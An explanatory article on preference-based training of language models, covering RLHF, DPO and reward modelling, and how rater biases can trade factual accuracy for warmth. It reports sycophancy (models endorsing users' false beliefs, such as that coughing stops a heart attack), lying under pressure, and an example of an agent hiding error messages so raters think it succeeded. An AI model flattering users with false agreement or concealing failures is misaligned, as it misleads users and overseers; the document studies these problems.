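# Style and factual accuracy in preference-based training of language models

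## How preference training works, and what counts as style and as accuracy

In preference training, a stage in making a chatbot, developers tune a language model on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. A raw language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Preference training, usually done after training the model to imitate example answers, teaches it to answer in a way people like. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used on a large scale in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is easier to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

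A person comparing two answers may react both to how each one sounds and to whether it is true, but records only a single choice. Whether training on such choices can improve tone and accuracy together depends on what influences the choices and how the training uses them.

Suppose a user is worried about a father with heart trouble. The user has read that coughing hard can stop a heart attack, believes it, and asks whether to teach him the trick. The belief is false. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, put the bare question to GPT-3, which replied that coughing can help. A chatbot could answer the worried user in any of four ways:

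| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "It's lovely that you're looking out for your dad. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, though. If he has chest pain, call an ambulance straight away." | "It's lovely that you're looking out for your dad. Yes, coughing hard can stop a heart attack, so do teach him." |
| **Plain** | "No. Coughing does not stop a heart attack. If he has chest pain, call an ambulance straight away." | "Yes. Coughing hard can stop a heart attack. Teach him." |

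### From comparisons to a tuned model

Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and pay people to write good answers to a set of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate those answers. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

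The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Other developers show two answers at a time, often with a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though they commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

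The four answers about coughing make six possible pairs. Two pairs differ only in tone and two only in accuracy. A rater comparing the two wrong answers, for example, can teach the model about warmth but not about hearts. In the fifth pair, one answer is warm and right and the other is plain and wrong, so raters who prefer warmth and raters who prefer accuracy would choose the same answer. Only the sixth pair, warm and wrong against plain and right, makes raters choose between warmth and accuracy. How often each kind of pair appears in a dataset therefore matters as much as how raters judge it.

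Preference labels also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Even with shared instructions and a screening test, pairs of raters agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time.

A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one score, $r(x,y)$. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

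$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

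$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Only differences enter the formula, so a score has no meaning on its own: add five points to every answer to a prompt and nothing changes. Nor does the formula contain any record of why an answer won. If raters liked the warm opening, or knew about heart attacks, both reasons end up in the same number.

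The last step changes the language model itself. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, normally the one that SFT produced. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

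The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another (zero when the two are identical). The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was fitted to, and because without it the model can collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

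The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty cheap, and the model moves further towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The exact solution shows how this works:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealized form, training reweights the reference model's answers by reward. Suppose the reference model gives answer A one time in ten and answer B otherwise, and A scores one point higher. A's share rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$, 69% with $\beta = 3$, and 94% with $\beta = 5$. A modest difference in score can therefore determine most of a model's answers if $\beta$ is large enough.

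In practice, developers approximate the solution with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and shifts the model towards those that scored well. Best-of-N sampling can also favour high-reward answers, without further training. The model drafts N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward, so increasing N has a similar effect to increasing $\beta$.

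DPO reaches the same objective by a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences. It cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the language model and no separate reward model:

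$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In effect, the language model serves as its own reward model. The two methods share an optimum only in the ideal case, but both assume the Bradley–Terry model, and both can pick up bias from the comparisons.

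DPO papers and the InstructGPT paper put $\beta$ in front of the KL term, so their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one above. A DPO run with a published $\beta$ of 0.1 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 10 here, and lowering the published value increases the optimization pressure.

None of the formulas depends on who does the comparing. Many teams use a language model as the judge, and Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models. In mathematics, a program can build the pairs by itself, with a correct answer as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. The comparisons used in preference training can be about taste, truth or both.

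### Style

Style is how an answer is expressed: its politeness, warmth, assertiveness, length and formatting. RLHF had an early reputation as "just style transfer". Lambert rejects that label in *Beyond “Just Style”*, arguing that style is central to the value users get.

Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments or expressions of interest, from negative politeness, which uses hedging and indirectness to avoid imposing on the listener. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, treat polite speech as a balance between informing people and keeping on good terms with them. In their example, a speaker tells a friend that a poem "wasn't terrible". This isn't false, but it gives the friend less information than "it was bad" would.

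Warmth is a narrower concept, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They measure it with an automatic score that is higher for language typical of friends than for language typical of strangers, and human raters confirmed that their tuned models came across as warmer. In the answers about coughing, the only warmth is in the opening sentence about looking out for one's father.

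Assertiveness is how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is right. "Coughing does not stop a heart attack" is more assertive than "coughing probably doesn't help much". A hedge such as "probably" may be polite or may express real doubt, and readers often cannot tell which. Length and formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) are the easiest parts of style to count. Lambert lists both among the known biases of preference data and considers them easier to detect and correct than a bias towards agreement.

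### Accuracy and how researchers measure it

Factual accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true. That sounds simple until an answer contains thirty claims, or none.

For long answers, researchers usually report factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. The standard measure is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked chatbots for biographies, split each one into short statements carrying one piece of information apiece, and counted the share that Wikipedia supported:

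$$\text{precision of an answer} = \frac{\text{number of supported statements}}{\text{number of statements}}$$

A model's score is its average precision over the prompts it did not decline. The ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58% and declined 14% of the time, while InstructGPT scored 42% and almost never declined. Precision does not measure completeness, which is how much of what the user needed to know the answer contains, so a model can raise its score by saying less. Statements near the end of the biographies were also less often right than those near the beginning. This makes length slightly awkward to classify as style, because a longer answer may be both more complete and less precise.

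TruthfulQA handles the same problem with two scores. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health and law, target common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "no comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore score informativeness separately, and compare the two scores to precision and recall. When a later study reports a gain on TruthfulQA, it helps to check which score improved.

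Shorter factual questions raise fewer of these difficulties. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 95,000 question–answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Its English part has 12,723 questions from the United States exam, each with four options in the version that *Medmarks* (2026) describes.

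Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its correctness. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. A model can be well calibrated but often wrong if its confidence is correspondingly low. One measure of confidence is the probability a model gives when asked whether its own answer is true, as in *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Assertiveness concerns the wording of an answer, which may not match the model's confidence.

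Honesty is saying what one believes, so measuring it in a language model requires a stand-in for belief. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to find one and measured only whether statements were true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, later proposed using the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. For each of 1,500 examples, they first gave the model a prompt with a motive for saying something false, such as a request to draft a press statement, and then asked the question neutrally several times. A second language model extracted the claim from each reply. The benchmark counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer, but does not count evasion as lying. One part of the benchmark asks for disinformation outright, and Ibrahim and colleagues use its 125 questions to test whether models will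 promote conspiracy theories.

The MASK results show why the distinction is needed. Among 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). In the coughing case, a model that says "no" to a neutral question and "yes" to the worried user is lying, but MASK counts it as accurate because the benchmark checks accuracy on the neutral answer. A model that says "yes" to everyone is inaccurate but, by this definition, honest. The two models need different remedies because only the second lacks the correct fact.

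These measures all assess the content of an answer, while win rate covers content and tone together. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges, human or automatic, prefer a model's answer to that of a fixed rival. Ouyang and colleagues used it as their main measure, and their labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Because win rate rests on the same kind of judgment as the training data, a high win rate shows that training produced answers judges prefer, but not how much of the gain came from factual accuracy.

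### Sycophancy, where the two meet

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even though it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes it as matching users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. Shapira and colleagues define it more exactly, by how often a model's answers endorse a false belief conveyed in the prompt. Their definition does not depend on tone, so the curt and kind wrong answers about coughing are equally sycophantic.

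In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy more broadly, as excessively preserving the user's face, a sociological term for the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. Of the five behaviours they measure, two concern wording (emotional validation and indirect language) and three concern substance, including accepting a premise that should be challenged. Their framework explains why sycophancy involves both style and accuracy, since pointing out an error threatens face however gently one does it. Only the warm and right answer has to contradict a frightened person, so a user may well find the warm and wrong answer warmer, even though both open with the same sentence. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the qualities that make an AI system feel warm and understanding may also make it sycophantic.

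Still, a warm answer doesn't have to agree with the user or say anything false, and experiments have varied warmth and agreement separately. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used chatbots with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, which differed only in how they responded to the user's views. Ibrahim and colleagues instead rewrote chatbot replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. The table of four answers also separates tone from accuracy, since only the claims change across a row and only the tone changes down a column.

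If tuned models still give up accuracy for warmth, or the reverse, the cause must lie in the training data, the raters, or the training procedure. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the data, because warm phrasing may tend to occur alongside accommodation in human writing, so that a model trained towards one also learns the other. Raters could be at fault if they reward agreement or fail to notice errors. Training could then magnify a slight bias in the reward, as the arithmetic of $\beta$ shows.

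Recent evidence points to more than one of these. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, from base model through SFT and preference optimization to release. They found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Because those later checkpoints include the SFT stage, where models learn by imitating answers and not from comparisons between them, preference judgments cannot fully explain this behaviour.

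## What mathematical analysis shows about a single preference score

A single score can reward both tone and accuracy, and it ranks answers correctly if raters perceive both qualities and trade one against the other at a fixed rate. Suppose every rater values correctness at 2 points and warmth at 1, measured in log-odds. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second.) Of the four answers about coughing, the warm and right one then scores 3, the plain and right one 2, the warm and wrong one 1, and the plain and wrong one 0. Training on this score favours both qualities, and it favours accuracy when an answer can have only one.

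### The case for one score

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers raters' true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can represent them. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to express those scores. They also give an exact test for whether such scores exist. Let $P(y, y')$ be how often the data for a prompt contain $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser. Scores exist if and only if

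$$\frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that raters compared, where $h$ attaches one positive number to each answer regardless of its rival. The reward is then $\log h(y)$.

A single preference score can rank answers by their average value even when raters are noisy or disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, fitted scores do this if the variation in an answer's value from one judgment to the next is independent across answers and follows the same distribution for each.

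Developers can also build data to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that drawing winners from one pool of answers and losers independently from another is enough. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. This method would suit a program that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, but the score reflects every difference between the pools. If warm openings are twice as common among the winners, and unrelated to anything else in the answers, a warm opening adds $\log 2$, or about 0.7 points.

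A perfect fit does not prove that the score measures what developers want. Xing (2026) makes this point in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* about raters who habitually favour a familiar format or a concise answer. Their choices can fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the habit reverses the ranking of any pair in which it outweighs the quality difference they noticed.

### When raters miss errors

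Now suppose the same raters notice an error only 30% of the time, and otherwise take the wrong answer for a right one. (The figure is invented. How often real raters notice errors is a question for experiments.) They compare the plain and right answer with the warm and wrong one. A rater who notices the error sees 2 points against 1 and picks the right answer 73% of the time. A rater who misses it sees two apparently correct answers, one of them warmer, and picks the plain one only 27% of the time. Overall, the right answer wins with probability

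$$0.3 \times 0.731 + 0.7 \times 0.269 = 0.41$$

A reward model fitted to this pair scores the warm, wrong answer 0.37 points above the plain, correct one, even though every rater who spots the error tends to prefer the correct answer. If the reference model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80%, training with $\beta = 5$ raises the wrong answer's share to about 62%. If raters noticed more than half of the errors, the correct answer would score higher, and the same training would make the model more accurate.

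The example leaves out the best answer, which is both warm and right. The same raters still prefer it to each of the other three, because nothing counts against it. If they compare all six pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives warmth about 0.9 points and accuracy about 0.5, instead of 1 and 2. Accuracy loses most of its weight but still raises an answer's score. If the reference model gave all four answers equally often, training with $\beta = 5$ would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 92%.

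The danger lies in prompts where warm and right answers are rare to begin with, which is plausible when being right means contradicting the user. With a less favourable starting mix, the same scores give these results:

| Answer | Starting share | After training, $\beta = 5$ | After training, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and right | 1% | 29% | 86% |
| Plain and right | 74% | 20% | 1% |
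| Warm and wrong | 20% | 51% | 13% |
| Plain and wrong | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| All right answers | 75% | 49% | 87% |

Accuracy falls and then recovers as optimization pressure grows, because the best answer, though rare at first, eventually replaces the others. The recovery in the last column is less certain than the fall because it depends on the training algorithm finding an answer that the reference model gives one time in a hundred, and on the reward model staying reliable that far from its data. Supplying more answers that are both warm and right at the SFT stage would avoid the problem without changing the reward.

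Inattention alone does not cause the reversal. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models chatbot users who sometimes pick an answer at random. If attentive raters would choose an answer with probability $p$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \frac{1}{2})$. With $\eta = 0.3$, the plain, correct answer would still win 57% of the time, down from 73%. Random choices move every preference towards 50% but never past it. The raters in the worked example do more harm because they miss errors but still respond to warmth.

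Xing generalizes the contrast by writing the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a rater would find after full deliberation, $a$ is the attention the rater gives to it, and $d$ is a pull from habit, answer order or format. A comparison near 50–50 may be "hard because close", with a small $\Delta$, or "hard because hidden", with a large $\Delta$ and very little attention. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as near ties. If attention is the same everywhere and $d$ is zero, the scores merely shrink and their order survives. Even then, weak attention is expensive: halving it quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better. Where attention is uneven, extra labels may not help at all. A million more raters of the kind in the worked example would only establish more precisely that the right answer wins 41%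 of the time.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what a model did and must guess the rest. Comparisons contain enough information to determine the best behaviour when raters see everything, but when they see only part, standard RLHF instead maximizes how good the behaviour looks to them. In one example, an AI agent tries to install software, fails, and hides the error messages. A rater who takes a clean log as a sign of success prefers this agent to one that failed and left the errors visible.

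Lang and colleagues prove that any behaviour that looks best to raters but is not has at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the result more than they would overestimate that of the truly best behaviour. Unfounded assertiveness in a chatbot would resemble this. The other is overjustification, in which the model gives up some real value so that raters stop underestimating it, for instance by filling the output with verbose logs. A chatbot's needlessly long defence of a sound answer would be similar. The proof assumes that raters reason sensibly from what they see, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. If raters knew exactly how the model behaves and drew perfect inferences from that, they would discount a reassuring answer by the right amount, and the behaviour that looked best would be the best. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.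 Another approach is to change RLHF to account for the raters' limited view when interpreting their choices. If developers know what raters believe about the parts they cannot see, this sometimes recovers the true values, but in other cases the comparisons fit more than one set of values.

### When the trade-off is not fixed

Whether a rater checked the facts is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is information that affects a judgment but never reaches the reward model. Other examples are the rater's identity and, if a dataset mixes labels collected under different instructions, the instruction the rater was following. Any of these can change how much warmth counts relative to accuracy, and the reward model has to combine the resulting judgments into one score per answer.

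Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting combines them by Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the candidates:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is smallest, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, and this requires

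$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

This means the fitted scores must predict each answer's average win rate correctly. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The result holds for unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

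What Borda count loses is how much raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers:

| Answer | Value to raters | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 6 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
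| C | 2 for every rater | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 | 2 |

(The Borda counts include a comparison of each answer with itself, scored as half a win.) A could be a blunt correction that is very valuable to raters who check the facts and worthless to the others, B a pleasant answer of modest use, and C a bland one. A has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to either other answer. Bradley–Terry fitting nevertheless ranks B first, because B beats C more reliably than A does and a win by one point counts as much as a win by eight.

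The order of A and B depends on how common C is, and A would come first if C made up less than a quarter of the candidates. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that near-duplicates can shift the fitted rewards of other answers. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others can prevent this shift, provided developers can define which answers count as similar.

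They also note that Borda count tends to favour answers with broad appeal over those that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Developers often want such a compromise in matters of taste, but broad acceptability does not make an answer to a factual question true.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the preference score. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A would then come first in the table. But majority voting makes the coughing example worse, because with a large panel of raters, a 59% preference for the warm but wrong answer becomes a nearly certain win.

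A quite different cause can produce almost the same data. In Xing's example, every rater agrees that A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but raters examine the difference between B and C much more closely than the other differences. With one choice of attention levels, A beats each of B and C about 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The fitted scores again put B above A. We cannot tell from comparisons alone whether raters disagree about value, as in the table, or agree about value but examine the differences unevenly, as in this example. Xing proves that many combinations of value, attention and habit explain any given set of win rates equally well.

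Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two answers, A and B. Suppose half of the raters consider B better than A by 3 points, and the other half consider it worse by 1. B is then better on average. If the first half instead consider B better by 1 point and the other half consider it worse by 3, B is worse on average. Raters split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices can always identify the answer with the higher average value.

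Sometimes no set of scores fits the preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences can form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose a cold answer has no errors, a neutral answer has one, and a warm answer has two. Raters who overlook small differences in tone may prefer the cold answer to the neutral one and the neutral one to the warm one, both for accuracy. They may still prefer the warm answer to the cold one because that difference in tone is too large to overlook. The first two preferences require the cold answer to score higher than the warm one, but the third requires the opposite.

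Xing analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention could cause these cycles, but so could differences in taste among visitors, because a group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member's preferences are consistent.

One alternative to a single score is to train directly on pairwise preferences, looking for a mix of answers that no rival mix beats on average, as in the method that Halpern and colleagues call Nash learning from human feedback. This handles cycles well but doesn't correct for errors that raters miss. It would still choose the warm, wrong answer over the plain, correct one, because the warm answer wins 59% of the time. Developers can also ask raters for more information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that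 pairwise choices cannot reveal which types of rater produced the data, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary to do so. Developers could also collect separate judgments of style and accuracy and train with several rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a single reward model that outputs a range of values for each answer, so that developers can at least see where hidden context matters. They tested the idea on conversations labelled partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in value when all labels concerned helpfulness, and 77% when all concerned harmlessness. For the mixed labels the figure was 53%, so the model had detected the conflict without access to the instructions behind each label. However, the method relies on inconsistent judgments, so it does not detect an error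 that every rater misses.

### How training turns a biased score into sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues follow a bias from the comparisons through the reward and into the model's behaviour. Take a prompt that conveys a false belief, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the exact solution of the RLHF objective, their covariance theorem gives the change in how often the model endorses the belief:

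$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g(y),\, e^{\beta r(y)}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry more of the weight $e^{\beta r}$ by which training multiplies each answer's probability. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The change then equals

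$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In the two-answer coughing example, $p$ is 0.2 and $m_1$ is about 6.5 times $m_0$, so the formula gives a rise of 42 percentage points, from 20% to 62%. The rise also depends on what the reference model has already learned. If it never produces an answer that endorses the belief, $p$ is zero and the formula gives no rise.

Under weak optimization pressure, the condition simplifies to a positive reward gap, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the gap may not predict the direction of change because $e^{\beta r}$ magnifies the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, so weak pressure increases sycophancy. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.25,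 however, the rare high-scoring corrections bring sycophancy below its level before training. Strong pressure can also increase sycophancy when correcting answers have the higher average reward, if a few flattering answers score unusually high.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank instead of its score. When there are only two possible answers, the size of the reward gap therefore makes no difference. If the warm but wrong answer scores even slightly higher and appears in 20% of drafts, the system returns it whenever at least one draft contains it, which happens 59% of the time with 4 drafts and 97% with 16.

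Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the only kind that bears directly on which group should score higher. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If the model holds only approximately, the average log-odds still predict the sign of the gap as long as they are large enough compared with the error of the fit.

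Because the average is over log-odds, the type of answer that wins more often can still receive the lower reward. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these comparisons and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They win 54% overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A few cases in which raters overwhelmingly reject a false answer can therefore offset many mild preferences for agreement.

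The gap can arise even if raters don't like agreement. In the coughing example, they only overlook errors and enjoy warmth. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may also choose the more supportive answer on the user's behalf, or share the user's misconception. They conjecture, but did not test, that if shared misconceptions are common, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

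They tested how common reward gaps are, using questions, mainly from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, to which Sharma and colleagues had added a user's mistaken view or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

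On most prompts, the reward was higher for correction. On the others, it is uncertain whether agreement caused the gap. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their two instructions may have produced different styles, with the agreeing answers sounding more encouraging, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the gap may be a preference for tone. This makes little practical difference to a user, since the false answer scores higher either way, but a developer would need to know whether to correct a preference for agreement or one for tone.

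A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, trained only with SFT. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some pattern like this was likely because the same reward model both divided the prompts and selected the answers. It is more informative that a gap measured on one model's answers predicted how another model's answers changed. The researchers also compared the SFT model with a version of it trained by PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic, which agrees with the theory, but this is only one pair of models.

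Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that changes the reward as little as possible. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that endorses it:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.37 points, equal to the warm and wrong answer's lead, so training leaves that answer's share at 20%. Among all models no more sycophantic than the reference model, the penalized model is closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty does not make the model less sycophantic than it was before RLHF. Because it applies equally to warm and plain agreement, it preserves the reward for correcting someone kindly instead of curtly. In principle, developers can therefore keep the gain in tone without accepting more false agreement.

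The penalty requires a way to detect agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer endorses a belief only through its framing, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

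The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give every answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models use one set of parameters for all prompts, so changing the score of one answer changes others. Borda count ranks one answer above another whenever every rater prefers it, but a reward model with shared parameters can fail to do so. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues that proves this for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features of each answer. The fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference because other comparisons have more influence on the weights. Accuracy could suffer in this way if the features capture tone better than truth. The theorem proves that such reversals can happen but does not show how often they occur in real reward models.

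## How human raters weigh style against accuracy

Raters reward accuracy when they notice it, but they miss many factual errors, especially in confidently worded answers, and they mark down answers that express doubt. Most of the evidence comes from crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, who also labelled much of the public preference data.

### Errors that raters mark and errors they miss

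Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which errors lower an answer's overall rating. They collected 900 texts that summarized news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be to receive it. A different group checked each text for ten kinds of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting like a person, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the prompt, and self-contradiction.

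A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusal lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each was so rare that the regression could hardly have detected an effect.

The small penalty for factual errors may understate how much raters care about truth. The people who gave overall ratings were not told to check facts, whereas those who marked errors were told to use Wikipedia or Google. The marks were also less reliable for factual errors than for any other kind of error, with an agreement score of 0.64, against 0.94 for refusals (1 is perfect agreement). Random mistakes in the marks make a regression underestimate the penalty for that kind of error.

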